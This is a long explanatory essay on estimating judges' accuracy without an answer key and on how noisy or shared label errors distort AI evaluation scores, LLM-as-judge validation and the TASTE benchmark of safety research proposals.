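Skilled judges can often be identified by how much they agree with their colleagues, even when nobody knows whether any particular colleague is good. In *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) averaged each judge's agreement with every other judge, a measure they call decision similarity. They proved that a more accurate judge will have higher expected similarity if the remaining judges are right more than half the time on average. In simulations, the link between accuracy and similarity weakened but usually held when judges' decisions were correlated, or when there were only ten cases.

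They then tested it on four existing sets of data.

| Judges | Cases | Rank correlation between similarity and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 101 radiologists | 155 mammograms | 0.56 |
| 40 dermatologists | 108 skin lesions | 0.83 |
| 90 forecasters | 94 geopolitical events | 0.84 |
| 99 members of the public | 1,000 questions on which of two cities is larger | 0.84 |

The accurate judges resembled each other, but the inaccurate ones did not resemble other inaccurate ones, because they made different mistakes.

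Kurvers and colleagues also selected judges by their similarity on some cases and measured their accuracy on others, so luck on the same cases could not have produced the result. The selected judges were well above average in accuracy, and 20 to 30 cases were usually enough to find them. Groups of three judges with high similarity also did better when they voted, mainly because their members were individually more accurate.

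This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for CWS because the samples are larger, most of the judges had experience of the work, and the test used fresh cases. The method also takes less effort, since nobody has to judge anything twice.

### When agreement misleads

The derivation gives each judge a single accuracy, but a doctor can be good at clearing healthy patients and bad at finding tumours. Dr Kaya, from the earlier example, misses 80% of tumours but clears 98% of healthy patients. Dr Jansen misses 20% and clears 90%. If one patient in ten has a tumour and all the other doctors are as good as Dr Jansen, Dr Jansen will agree with them on 81% of patients and Dr Kaya on 83%. Dr Kaya would therefore score higher on decision similarity, despite missing four times as many tumours.

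This may be one reason the correlation was lowest for mammograms. Only 17% of the women had cancer, and Kurvers and colleagues gave equal weight to accuracy on women with and without it. They suggest treating the two kinds of accuracy separately in future work.

Judging people by their similarity to the group can also count against someone who is better than the group. *Aggregating Subjective Forecasts* (Ashton and Ashton, 1985) used 42 forecasts from each of 13 employees of Time, Inc., who predicted how many pages of advertising *Time* magazine would sell in a year. The worst forecaster was off by 20% on average and the best by 3.9%. The group's average forecast was off by 7.2%, compared with 10.5% for the typical individual, so closeness to it should help to identify the poor forecasters. But the best forecaster's error was 3.3 percentage points smaller than the group's, so the two sets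 of forecasts must have differed by an average of at least 3.3% of actual sales. Choosing the person closest to the group's forecast could easily have meant passing over the best forecaster.

Alison Ashton examined the link between consensus and accuracy in a separate paper the same year. Later researchers have cited that paper when discussing the use of agreed answers in place of correct ones.

Ashton and Ashton also tried weighting the forecasts by the forecasters' seniority, which did worse than weighting everyone equally. An experienced executive ranked the 13 forecasters by expected accuracy, and weights based on that ranking brought the error below 6%. The executive had worked with them for six to eight years and had probably seen how some of their earlier forecasts turned out. One executive's success is weak evidence, but it suggests that a colleague's opinion of someone's past work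 can be more useful than that person's seniority.

Agreement is a poor guide to accuracy when judges share a mistaken shortcut. Davis, Kennedy and Maines (2000), in *The relation between consensus and accuracy in low-to-moderate accuracy tasks*, asked auditors how often errors occur in the accounts of companies in three industries. In manufacturing, auditors who agreed more with the others were more accurate. In natural resources this was true only of auditors with more than 12 months' experience of the industry, and in banking only of those with more than 36 months'. The less experienced auditors seem to have assumed that the errors would be like those in manufacturing, which would explain why they agreed with each other without being accurate.

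The same thing happens on wicked cases, where most judges are wrong. Kurvers and colleagues found that similarity to other judges predicted accuracy on kind cases but not on wicked ones. Similarity can identify people who are good overall, but not those who can solve the cases that mislead most judges.

McCoy and Prelec (2016) point out that much research on combining opinions relies on a similar assumption. The assumption goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. According to the theorem, if each voter independently has a better than even chance of being right, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. McCoy and Prelec avoid this assumption by using people's predictions of how others will answer.

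Suppose seven of ten radiologists call a shadow a tumour and three call it harmless. The seven expect 90% of their colleagues to say "tumour". The three know that this kind of shadow fools most people, so they expect 80%. The average prediction is 87%, but only 70% say "tumour". "Harmless" is therefore more popular than the group predicted, and choosing the surprisingly popular answer gives the right diagnosis. But the method only works if some judges know both the answer and the mistake that others will make.

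Agreement can also be misleading in a group that is right most of the time, if some members tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose six of ten doctors work independently and are right 80% of the time. The other four trained together, always give the same answers, and are right 60% of the time. On average, each of the four will agree with the other nine doctors 71% of the time, compared with 63% for each of the six better doctors. Kurvers and colleagues warn that such differences between subgroups can break the link between agreement and accuracy, although they found no sign of them in their data. But *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* cites research by Burnap and colleagues on engineering designs, which found clusters of evaluators who were consistently wrong alongside a cluster of experts.

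Judges also need to answer before they see what others think. Otherwise someone can achieve high agreement by copying.

Weiss and Shanteau have criticised using consensus to identify experts because people may agree on poor answers, as the auditors did. But the objection also applies to CWS, since a judge can repeat a poor answer. In Weiss's own tests, consensus tracked accuracy more closely than CWS did. Consensus is a reasonable guide in tasks that people generally do well. It is a bad test of whether a profession has any skill, since astrologers who learned from the same books may also agree.

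### Estimating errors and answers together

Counting agreements gives every colleague's opinion the same weight. It would be better to give more weight to the accurate colleagues, but that requires knowing who they are. The statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way round this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). Their algorithm starts with a rough guess at the right answers and uses it to estimate each judge's error rates. It then uses those error rates to calculate the probable answers, and repeats the two steps.

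Suppose three doctors examine six scans for tumours. The starting chance of a tumour is simply the share of doctors who said "yes".

| Scan | Lea | Milo | Nina | Starting chance of a tumour | Chance after one iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 100% | 98% |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 67% | 89% |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | 67% | 78% |
| 4 | no | no | yes | 33% | 12% |
| 5 | no | no | no | 0% | 2% |
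| 6 | no | no | no | 0% | 2% |

To estimate the doctors' error rates, we count a scan with a 67% chance of showing a tumour as two thirds of a tumour and one third of a healthy scan. The six scans then contain 2.67 tumours and 3.33 healthy scans. Lea said "yes" to scans 1 and 2, which account for 1.67 of the tumours, so her detection rate is 1.67 / 2.67 = 62.5%. They also account for 0.33 of the healthy scans, so her false-alarm rate is 0.33 / 3.33 = 10%.

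| | Lea | Milo | Nina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours detected | 62.5% | 87.5% | 75% |
| False alarms | 10% | 20% | 30% |

We can now recalculate the chance of a tumour on each scan. On scan 3, Lea said "no" and the others said "yes". If there is a tumour, the probability of those three answers is 0.375 × 0.875 × 0.75 = 0.246. If there isn't, it is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054. Tumours make up 44% of the scans, so we multiply the first figure by 0.44 and the second by 0.56, which gives 0.109 and 0.030. The chance of a tumour is 0.109 / (0.109 + 0.030), or 78%.

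Scans 2 and 3 both had two votes to one for a tumour, but scan 2 now has the higher chance. Lea seldom raises false alarms, so her "yes" is stronger evidence than Nina's.

The new chances give new error rates, which give new chances, and so on until the figures stop changing. In this example they settle on Milo's answer to every scan, so he appears infallible. Six scans are far too few to support that conclusion. A real analysis needs many more cases and at least three judges, because with only two, a disagreement doesn't show which judge is wrong.

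Unlike decision similarity, the Dawid–Skene model separates missed tumours from false alarms, so it would expose Dr Kaya if the test included enough tumours. It can even use the answers of a judge who is usually wrong, by treating her "yes" as evidence for "no".

But the algorithm still depends on the majority usually being right. The doctors' answers would fit equally well if all three were usually wrong, saying "yes" for healthy patients and "no" for ill ones. The algorithm avoids this interpretation only because it uses their votes as its first estimate of who is ill.

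The model also assumes that, among patients with the same true condition, one judge's errors are unrelated to another's. This assumption fails when judges have learned the same wrong rule or struggle with the same difficult scans. The model then counts their shared mistakes as independent confirmation so, like decision similarity, it can rate a group of judges highly because they make the same mistakes.

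### Ranking without an answer key

In *Inferring Expertise in Knowledge and Prediction Ranking Tasks*, Lee, Steyvers and colleagues (2012) applied a similar idea to rankings. Seventy students put lists in order, such as American presidents by date or countries by area. They also predicted the final order of teams in an American football season and contestants in the television competition *Survivor*.

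The model assumes that each item has a position on a scale that everybody shares. A person's impression of an item is a random draw from a bell curve centred on that position, and the person ranks the items by these impressions. The width of the curve, its standard deviation, differs between people, and a narrower curve represents greater expertise. If two items are one unit apart, someone with a standard deviation of 0.5 will reverse them 8% of the time, and someone with a standard deviation of 2, 36% of the time. A computer estimates the shared positions and each person's standard deviation from the rankings alone.

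The table shows how well this estimate predicted accuracy in five of the eight tasks, compared with the students' own ratings of their knowledge beforehand and their confidence afterwards. A positive number means that students who were rated higher on that measure tended to be more accurate.

| Task | Own rating before | Confidence after | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidents | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
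| Countries by area | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Football teams | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| World cities by population | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| *Survivor* contestants | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0.40 |

The model was better than self-assessment in all eight tasks, including the two in which students predicted outcomes that had not yet been decided. However, the correlations show how well the model identified the best rankings in a set, not whether the same students would do well again. A student who ranked the presidents well by luck would look expert on both measures. When the group's shared order is close to the truth, anyone close to the group will also be accurate, which helps explain the figure of 0.95.

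Lee and colleagues point out that the model measures only relative skill, so it can identify the best person in an unskilled group without showing that the group is unskilled. It is also unlikely to work if most people hold the same false belief, or if several answers are justifiable, as may happen when people come from different cultures.

Each student ranked each list only once, so the standard deviation in the model does not show whether a student was inconsistent or consistently wrong. A student who firmly believes that Brazil is larger than Canada will seem imprecise, although he would give the same wrong order every time.

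### When are repeated judgements worth the trouble?

The methods need different data and make different assumptions.

| Method | Data | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| CWS index | Repeated judgements by each judge | What the judge responds to is what matters |
| Decision similarity | One judgement per case from several judges | Most judges are usually right, and no group shares its errors |
| Dawid–Skene model | One judgement per case from at least three judges | As for similarity, with stable error rates for each judge |
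| Ranking model | One ranking each from many people | People share one underlying order, which is close to the truth |

When several competent judges are available, a judge's agreement with the others is usually a better guide to skill than consistency across repeated judgements of the same case, because agreement draws on what other people know. Repeated judgements are most useful when there is nobody to compare the judge with, as with a hospital's only specialist in a rare disease. Even then, they can show that the specialist's judgements are too erratic to be accurate, but they can't show that the judgements are right.

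Repeat judgements can also help explain why a judge disagrees with everyone else. Suppose a Dawid–Skene analysis estimates that two pathologists, Olga and Piet, are each wrong about 20% of slides. When they judge the slides again, Olga changes 4% of her answers and Piet changes 24%. The formula that links flip rates to recurring errors implies that Olga repeats 90% of her errors and Piet only 40%. The hospital could catch many of Piet's mistakes by asking him to look again, but Olga would mostly repeat hers.

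Olga may also be wrong less often than the model estimates. If she has a stable reason for disagreeing, she could be the one person who recognises a wicked case, so it is worth asking her to explain her answers. There is less reason to ask Piet, who often disagrees with himself.

Researchers who include repeat ratings in a model have to allow for these recurring errors. In Dawid and Skene's example, five anaesthetists rated 45 patients' fitness for anaesthesia from a standard form. One anaesthetist rated every form three times, and the model treated his ratings as independent, given the patient's true condition. Suppose a doctor detects 80% of tumours and wrongly reports a tumour in 20% of healthy scans. If tumours and healthy scans are equally common, one "yes" from him makes the odds of a tumour 4 to 1, and three independent ones would make them 64 to 1. But if his second and third answers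 always repeat his first, the odds should stay at 4 to 1.

Repeated judgements would not have exposed the auditors who were new to banking. These auditors would probably have made the same guess about manufacturing again, so they would have looked consistent and in agreement with each other. Davis and colleagues could tell the guess was poor only because they knew how often errors occurred in banks' accounts.

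## What do noisy expert labels do to an AI system's score?

Developers often score an AI system by the share of its answers that match experts' labels. Errors in those labels usually make a good system look less accurate than it is and shrink the differences between systems' scores. But a system that makes the same mistakes as the experts can score higher than one that is right more often.

### Labels that are sometimes wrong

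Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability a, while each label is right with probability q. If their errors are independent, the formula for agreement between two judges gives the system's expected score:

expected score = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

The table shows the results when 85% of the labels are right.

| System's true accuracy | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 85% |
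| 95% | 81.5% |
| 90% | 78% |
| 85% (as good as the experts) | 74.5% |
| 50% (guessing) | 50% |

A perfect system scores only 85%, because every wrong label makes one of its right answers look like a mistake. The differences between systems also shrink:

difference in scores = difference in accuracy × (2q − 1)

With q at 85%, a real difference of 10 percentage points becomes 7. With q at 70% it becomes 4, and with q at 50% it disappears.

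Smaller differences take more test cases to detect. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) calculates how many noisily labelled cases are worth one perfectly labelled case, and finds that the number can be surprisingly low. The number depends heavily on the system's accuracy. If we compare the variances of the accuracy estimates from noisy and clean labels, with q at 85%, one clean case is worth about 2.6 noisy ones for a system that is 80% accurate, but about 6.5 for one that is 95% accurate. The number is higher for the more accurate system because wrong labels outnumber its mistakes three to one.

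Wrong labels do less damage when questions have many possible answers. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) assumes that two systems do equally well on the wrongly labelled cases, so that if 15% of the labels are wrong, the difference between the systems' scores shrinks by only 15%. This is roughly right when there are many possible wrong answers, since neither system will often give the same wrong answer as the label. The assumption fails on yes-or-no questions, where the more accurate system does worse on the wrongly labelled cases because only the wrong answer scores a point.

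Test designers can make the problem worse by keeping only hard cases. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that image tests built from the pictures that models fail on contain a higher share of wrong labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pictures have wrong labels, and a model recognises 90% of the pictures. It will fail on about 95 of the correctly labelled pictures and appear to fail on nearly all of the 50 mislabelled ones. About a third of the pictures in a test built from these failures would have wrong labels, compared with 5% in the original.

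### Agreement between experts is not a ceiling

A system scored against an expert's labels can score higher than the rate at which experts agree with each other. Suppose two experts each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on 74.5% of cases, but a system that is right 95% of the time, with errors independent of theirs, scores 81.5% against either expert's labels. Both experts' errors reduce their agreement, whereas only errors in the labels reduce a perfect system's score, so the ceiling in this example is 85%. Many researchers have treated agreement between experts as the highest score a system can reach, since it seems odd that a machine could agree with people more than they agree with each other. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) made this its main hypothesis.

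*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses simulations to show that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two simulated annotators labelled cases by the same rule but with a lot of random error, and a simple statistical model learned from 1,000 of their labels. On new cases, the kappa between the model and the annotators averaged about 0.35, compared with 0.16 between the annotators themselves, because the model had learned the rule without the random errors.

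The model also did better than the annotators when they had different thresholds for saying "yes", because it learned a compromise that was closer to each of them than they were to each other. It was most likely to do worse than them when it lacked information they used. Richie and colleagues point out that two annotators who follow the same rule are equivalent to one person who labels everything twice. A judge's consistency is therefore not a ceiling for a system either.

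Real systems have also scored above the level of human agreement, the supposed limit. Richie and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Boguslav and Cohen that found 20 such systems. Richie and colleagues suspect that the belief in this limit has survived partly because most earlier systems did fall short of human agreement, and partly because it makes a system look closer to perfect than it is. The belief can also waste money. In 2015, one team collected new word-similarity ratings because systems had reached the level of human agreement on the older sets, which might still have been useful.

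In *MedSkillAudit*, Hou, Lao and colleagues (2026) built an automated auditor for "skills", the packages of instructions and code that AI agents use in medical research. The auditor and two experts each scored 75 skills from 0 to 100. The intraclass correlation (ICC) between the experts was 0.30. The paper calls human agreement a "realistic reference ceiling" for an automated system, yet the auditor's ICC with the average of the two experts was higher, at 0.45.

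An ICC of 0.30 between two experts does not limit the auditor to 0.30. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of the two experts has a reliability of 0.46. A system that perfectly reproduced the opinion they share would correlate with that average at √0.46, or 0.68. (The 0.30 is itself so uncertain that this ceiling could be anywhere from about 0.38 to 0.81.)

The comparison also favours the auditor, because its scores are compared with the average of two experts, while each expert's scores are compared with one other expert's. If a third expert were as reliable as the first two, we would expect an ICC of about 0.36 between that expert and their average. The auditor's ICC of 0.45 is higher, but its 95% confidence interval (0.25 to 0.61) includes 0.36. We estimate from the published differences that the auditor was typically about 15 points from the experts' average, and that a third expert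 would have been about 16 points away.

The experts also sorted the skills into four categories, from "reject" to "production ready". On this measure, they agreed with each other more than the auditor agreed with their consensus (weighted kappa of 0.27 versus 0.22). On skills for academic writing, the auditor tended to give low scores where the experts gave high ones (an ICC of −0.57), partly because it penalised cautious scientific phrasing that the experts liked. Overall, the auditor probably agrees with the experts about as well as another expert would, but not on every kind of skill.

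### Systems that share the experts' errors

The calculations so far assume that the system and the experts make unrelated mistakes. In practice, the same cases may mislead both, or the system may have learned from the experts' labels. The table compares two invented systems on 100 yes-or-no cases, 15 of which have the wrong label.

| | Independent system | Copying system |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 85 correctly labelled cases | 81 | 80 |
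| Right answers on the 15 wrongly labelled cases | 14 | 3 |
| True accuracy | 95% | 83% |
| Score against the labels | 82% | 92% |

The copying system makes more than three times as many mistakes but scores 10 points higher. It even beats a perfect system, which would score 85%. The general rule for yes-or-no questions is

score − accuracy = share of labels that are wrong × (share of wrong labels repeated − share avoided)

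The copying system's score overstates its accuracy by 0.15 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 9 percentage points. A score overstates accuracy whenever a system repeats more than half of the wrong labels.

A very high score can be enough to show that a system has repeated wrong labels. If 15% of the labels are wrong, a system that scores 92% must have repeated at least 7 of every 15 wrong labels, so it is at most 93% accurate. A system that scores 100% has repeated all of them and is only 85% accurate. Lam and Stork also derived upper and lower limits on a system's true error rate when its errors are not independent of the labeller's.

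In *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024), AI models that sorted recordings of brain activity into normal and abnormal matched the labels more often than experts usually agree with each other. One team had labelled all the recordings, so the models could learn that team's judgement. On a second dataset, where the researchers expected the usual level of disagreement, the models only approached the top of the 82% to 88% range that earlier studies had found for experts.

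A system that scores above human agreement may therefore be better than the experts or may have learned their habits. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) warns that a system that outscores a realistic model of a human may be learning noise in the dataset. But Cormack and Kołcz found in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that the best spam filters made fewer errors than labels from users' feedback or outside adjudicators, even when the filters had learned from labels of the same kind. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only with labels that don't share the original labels' errors.

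An AI system can copy experts' errors only if they follow a pattern. It can learn to misread a certain shadow the way experts always do, but it can't predict a purely random mistake in a new label. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) added the same systematic errors to the labels used to train models and the labels used to check them. The models still appeared to perform well when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

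Shared errors can also distort studies of how much AI helps people. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), people classified 50 medical images with and without AI assistance. Assistance raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when measured against the original labels. The gain was about half as large, from 78.4% to 80.8%, when measured against an independent radiologist standard, which left 27 unambiguous images. If the AI had learned errors in the original labels, following its advice would have moved people towards those labels without making them more accurate. But the two results come from different sets of images. The second set was also unbalanced, so giving the most common answer every time would have scored 77.8%, the same as the AI.

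Shared errors are especially likely when AI models supply the labels. *JABER* (2026) points out that AI graders that share training data, instructions or a model family tend to make similar mistakes, so ten matching labels from them may be much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

### Correcting for unreliable labels

Researchers sometimes estimate what a correlation would have been without random error. This is called correction for attenuation, and it reverses the effect that limits a noisy judge's accuracy:

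corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Hallmen and André (2026), in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, applied the correction for unreliability to ratings of practice conversations between trainee teachers and people playing parents. On 24 conversations, one expert's rating correlated at 0.57 with the average of four experts' ratings on a similar question. The single rating had a reliability of 0.53 and the average had a reliability of 0.82, so the corrected correlation is 0.57 / √(0.53 × 0.82), or about 0.86. Hallmen and André conclude that both ratings measure the same thing.

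Both sets of ratings came from people, so the 0.86 describes the experts and not an AI system. It may also be too high, because the correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. The same four experts produced both the single ratings and the average, so an expert's lasting opinion of a conversation could affect both.

Hallmen and André also built an AI system that predicted the experts' ratings in three groups of conversations. The last column below corrects the system's results for noise in the experts' ratings but not in its predictions, because users receive the predictions with whatever noise they contain.

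| Conversations | System's correlation with expert ratings | Reliability of one expert | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and patient, tick bites | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Doctor and parent, vaccination | 0.52 | 0.77 to 0.85 | 0.56 to 0.59 |
| Teacher and parent | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.82 |

The system did best on the conversations with the least reliable ratings, so the correction widens its lead there. It learned only from the other two groups when predicting each one, so it could not have picked up the habits of the teacher group's experts from their ratings. Hallmen and André treat the square root of reliability as a rough guide rather than a strict ceiling, because their results are rank correlations.

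The corrected figure depends heavily on the estimate of reliability. On six vaccination conversations that several experts rated, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.24, partly because the conversations were of similar quality. Using 0.24 as the reliability would give a corrected correlation of 1.06, which is impossible. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) cuts such values back to 1, which does not fix the underlying estimate, and acknowledges that underestimated reliabilities inflated its corrected correlations.

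Small samples add to the uncertainty. With 24 conversations, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.57 is roughly 0.22 to 0.79. Correcting both ends for label noise widens the interval, which then runs from 0.33 to above 1.

Scores on yes-or-no questions have an equivalent correction:

estimated accuracy = (score − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1)

A system that scores 81.5% has an estimated accuracy of 95% if 85% of the labels are right, 89% if 90% are right, and an impossible 102.5% if 80% are right. Lehner proposed estimating the experts' accuracy from how often they agree. Two equally good experts who agree on 74.5% of cases must each be right 85% of the time, if their errors are independent and they are right more than half the time. As with the Dawid–Skene model, shared mistakes make the experts seem more accurate than they are.

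Even a perfect correction removes only random error. The corrected score estimates how well a system would match the average opinion of many similar experts. If those experts overrate long answers, a system that also overrates them will score higher for doing so.

Uncorrected correlations can also be hard to interpret. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 studies in which the correlation between AI graders' scores and experts' scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. A correlation of 0.69 is almost the highest possible if the experts' ratings have a reliability of 0.50, but well below the maximum if their reliability is 0.90. Researchers should therefore report the observed correlation and the reliability of the ratings alongside any corrected figure.

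### What counts as human level?

A claim that a system has reached human level depends on how researchers measured the humans. If each expert is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, a reference label set by the majority answer of three of them is right 94% of the time. The table shows four possible human baselines and how accurate a system would have to be to match each one's score against the majority labels.

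| Human baseline | Human score | System accuracy needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| One expert against another | 74.5% | 78% |
| A fourth expert against the majority of the three | 80.7% | 85% |
| One of the three against the majority, including their own vote | 87.3% | 92% |
| The majority of three new experts against the majority of the first three | 88.6% | 94% |

The first baseline is too low because it compares an expert with one noisy colleague, whereas the system is compared with a more reliable panel. A system worse than every expert could match it. The medical audit has the same mismatch.

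The third baseline is too hard, because each expert's own errors help set the labels. If two experts wrongly say "yes", "yes" becomes the label and both score a point. To avoid this, researchers can score each expert against a panel that excludes that expert, and score the system against the same reduced panels.

The second baseline is right if the system would replace one expert, and the fourth is right if it would replace a panel. In this example, a system that is 90% accurate is better than any single expert but worse than three experts who vote.

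The choice of expert can matter as much as the choice of panel. *Rule Writing or Annotation* compared seven people who marked basic noun phrases in 100 sentences. They were scored against the same standard, on a measure that penalizes both missed and false phrases, and their scores ranged from 83.9 to 92.9 out of 100. A system that scored 88 would have done better than two of them and worse than the other five.

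### Questions with no single right answer

All these calculations assume that every case has one right answer, even if the experts miss it. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* shows that some cases have more than one. If a picture labelled "hamster" also shows a cup, both answers are right, and a system that says "cup" has not made a mistake. This differs from a picture of a crab labelled "lobster", where the label is wrong and someone can correct it.

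Questions about whether an AI system's reply is helpful or toxic often have more than one reasonable answer. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two causes. A task is ambiguous if it lacks context, for example when nobody can tell whether an insult was a joke between friends. It is vague if it depends on a poorly defined concept, such as "toxic". An expert who finds two answers reasonable may give one today and the other next month, which raises her flip rate even though neither answer is wrong.

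Most tests nevertheless make experts choose one answer. Suppose that of 100 comments, 40 are clearly toxic, 30 are clearly harmless and 30 could be either. The experts have to choose, and they call all 30 unclear comments toxic. One AI grader gets every clear comment right but calls the unclear ones harmless, so it agrees with the experts on 70 comments. Another calls the unclear ones toxic but gets 10 clear comments wrong, so it agrees on 90. If the experts and both graders could instead mark both answers as reasonable, and all did so for the 30 unclear comments, the first grader would agree with the experts on all 100 comments and the second still on only 90.

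*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) tested nine AI models as graders on 11 rating tasks. Graders chosen for their agreement with forced choices, where raters had to pick a single answer, performed up to 31% worse than graders chosen by letting raters select every reasonable answer. In one comparison on toxic comments, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small second to last under forced choice, but Mistral Small was the best grader when raters could select several answers. Both models are now old, but newer ones could also settle unclear cases differently from people.

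When experts must each pick a single answer, their labels can hide whether they also consider another answer reasonable, and collecting more labels does not solve this. If half the experts say "toxic" and half say "harmless", each may be certain, or all of them may consider both answers reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in general, labels can distinguish these cases only if the task includes an option for every combination of reasonable answers. On a yes-or-no question, adding "maybe" is enough, provided that raters know to use it whenever they consider both answers reasonable.

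Researchers also need to know why experts disagree before they try to reduce the disagreement. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) points out that problems from different parts of the labelling process can look the same when researchers measure only agreement. For example, raters may disagree about what is "toxic" because the definition is unclear or because they are rushing, and fixing one of these problems will not fix the other.

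Guerdan and colleagues argue that the people who use an AI grader should decide how to treat unclear cases. A website moderator may want to remove every comment that could reasonably count as toxic, whereas a researcher measuring how common abuse is may want to count only the clear cases.

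## How reliable are the expert ratings now used to evaluate AI systems?

Experts who rate the work of AI systems often agree only slightly more than they would by chance. Random disagreement is most harmful when an evaluation has to detect a small difference between systems. When one system is far ahead, random disagreement has little effect on the result, and preferences that the raters share are the bigger danger.

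### Safety researchers and research proposals

Baig and colleagues built TASTE to test whether an AI model can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher preferred. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions, such as why defences that do well in tests fail against new attacks. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (as good as a full-time researcher's). Four of them worked on each question.

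The researchers first worked alone and reported weak, medium or strong confidence for each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of someone outside their discussion, so persuading a partner could not raise the figures. The table excludes ties, so random preferences would agree 50% of the time.

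| Judgements compared | Agreement | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 328 |
| All, after discussion | 49% | 285 |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 70 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 58 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% | 18 |
| The same, but for proposals that answer different questions | 79% | 135 |
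| Final benchmark | 77% | 85 |

The rise from 53% to 68% that Baig and colleagues emphasise compares different sets of judgements. Across all judgements, agreement fell slightly after discussion. Among strong-confidence judgements it rose from 59% to 68%, which could easily be chance with so few comparisons. Agreement on the weak and medium judgements fell, so discussion may have helped researchers recognise which of their opinions were well founded without bringing their opinions much closer together.

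The low starting figure is partly due to how the proposals were chosen. The system wrote 80 proposals for each question, and AI models then cut these to three, partly by estimated quality. Nearly three quarters of the researchers' scores were 2 or 3, and this narrow range lowers agreement, as with the essays from a selective school.

The final benchmark includes many pairs of proposals that answer different questions. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues compared one researcher's score for the first with another's score for the second to see which was higher. Differences in the researchers' strictness can therefore hide differences between the proposals, as they do when candidates have different examiners.

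In a blog post about the test, Baig and colleagues also report the more common measure, which compares the label with the scores of one other researcher who rated both proposals. Agreement on this measure was 83%, but it covers only 50 of the benchmark's 92 pairs. The 77% and 83% estimates use different pairs as well as different methods, so strictness may not explain the whole gap.

Neither figure is precise. Even if the 85 pairs used to calculate the 77% were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 67% to 85%. The 71% agreement among GDPval's graders falls within that range.

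### What filtering does to the benchmark

A pair of proposals entered the TASTE benchmark only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. Strongly confident researchers scored the two proposals differently in 979 pairs, but by at least two points in only 166. TASTE therefore tests whether a model can recognise differences that seemed large and obvious to one person. Research funders often have to choose between proposals that are close in quality, and the researchers hardly agreed with each other on such pairs.

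The filter also keeps more labels from some researchers than from others. A researcher who is rarely sure, or who rates almost everything a 2 or a 3, will supply few labels. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, that researcher and two others together supplied 79, and four supplied none. A model could therefore do well on TASTE by learning the preferences of two or three people.

Some proposals also appear many times. One was in 40 of the 166 pairs before Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten. If everyone dislikes a proposal, every pair that contains it will tend to show agreement, so ten such pairs are much weaker evidence than ten unrelated ones. Four proposals still account for 40 of the 92 pairs. On the other 52, researchers agree about 70% of the time. Agreement also depended on which pairs were dropped, ranging from 70% to 82% when they were chosen at random.

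Baig and colleagues tested the confidence and score-gap rules on the same judgements that supplied the benchmark, so new researchers might agree somewhat less than 77% of the time. Nobody carried out the projects, so it is also unknown whether the preferred proposals were better.

### Ten minutes per proposal

One criticism of TASTE is that the researchers had too little time. They had 90 minutes to score the 15 proposals for five questions and another 60 minutes to discuss them, a total of ten minutes per proposal. Each proposal was only about 250 words, so they had time to read it carefully but hardly enough to look up earlier work or think through whether an experiment would succeed.

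The recorded discussions suggest that haste caused some of the disagreement. Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will work | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, novelty and feasibility | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know about earlier work | 9% |
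| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

More time could have prevented many of the misreadings and some of the gaps in knowledge, which together make up about a quarter of the disagreements. It would probably have helped less with the first two causes. If one researcher expects a technique to work and another expects it to fail, they may keep disagreeing until somebody tries it.

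A related experiment shows how ratings this noisy can make a comparison useless. Baig and colleagues also asked researchers to compare proposals by people with proposals from their AI system, and the system's proposals with those of the same AI model used without the extra steps. These proposals were about twice as long, and the researchers did not discuss them or report their confidence. Both comparisons ended close to 50–50, but this does not show that the three kinds of proposal were equally good. The researchers agreed with each other only about 50% of the time, and ratings close to random will produce a near-tie whatever the real difference is. Baig and colleagues attribute most of the result to noise and conclude that the researchers needed more time.

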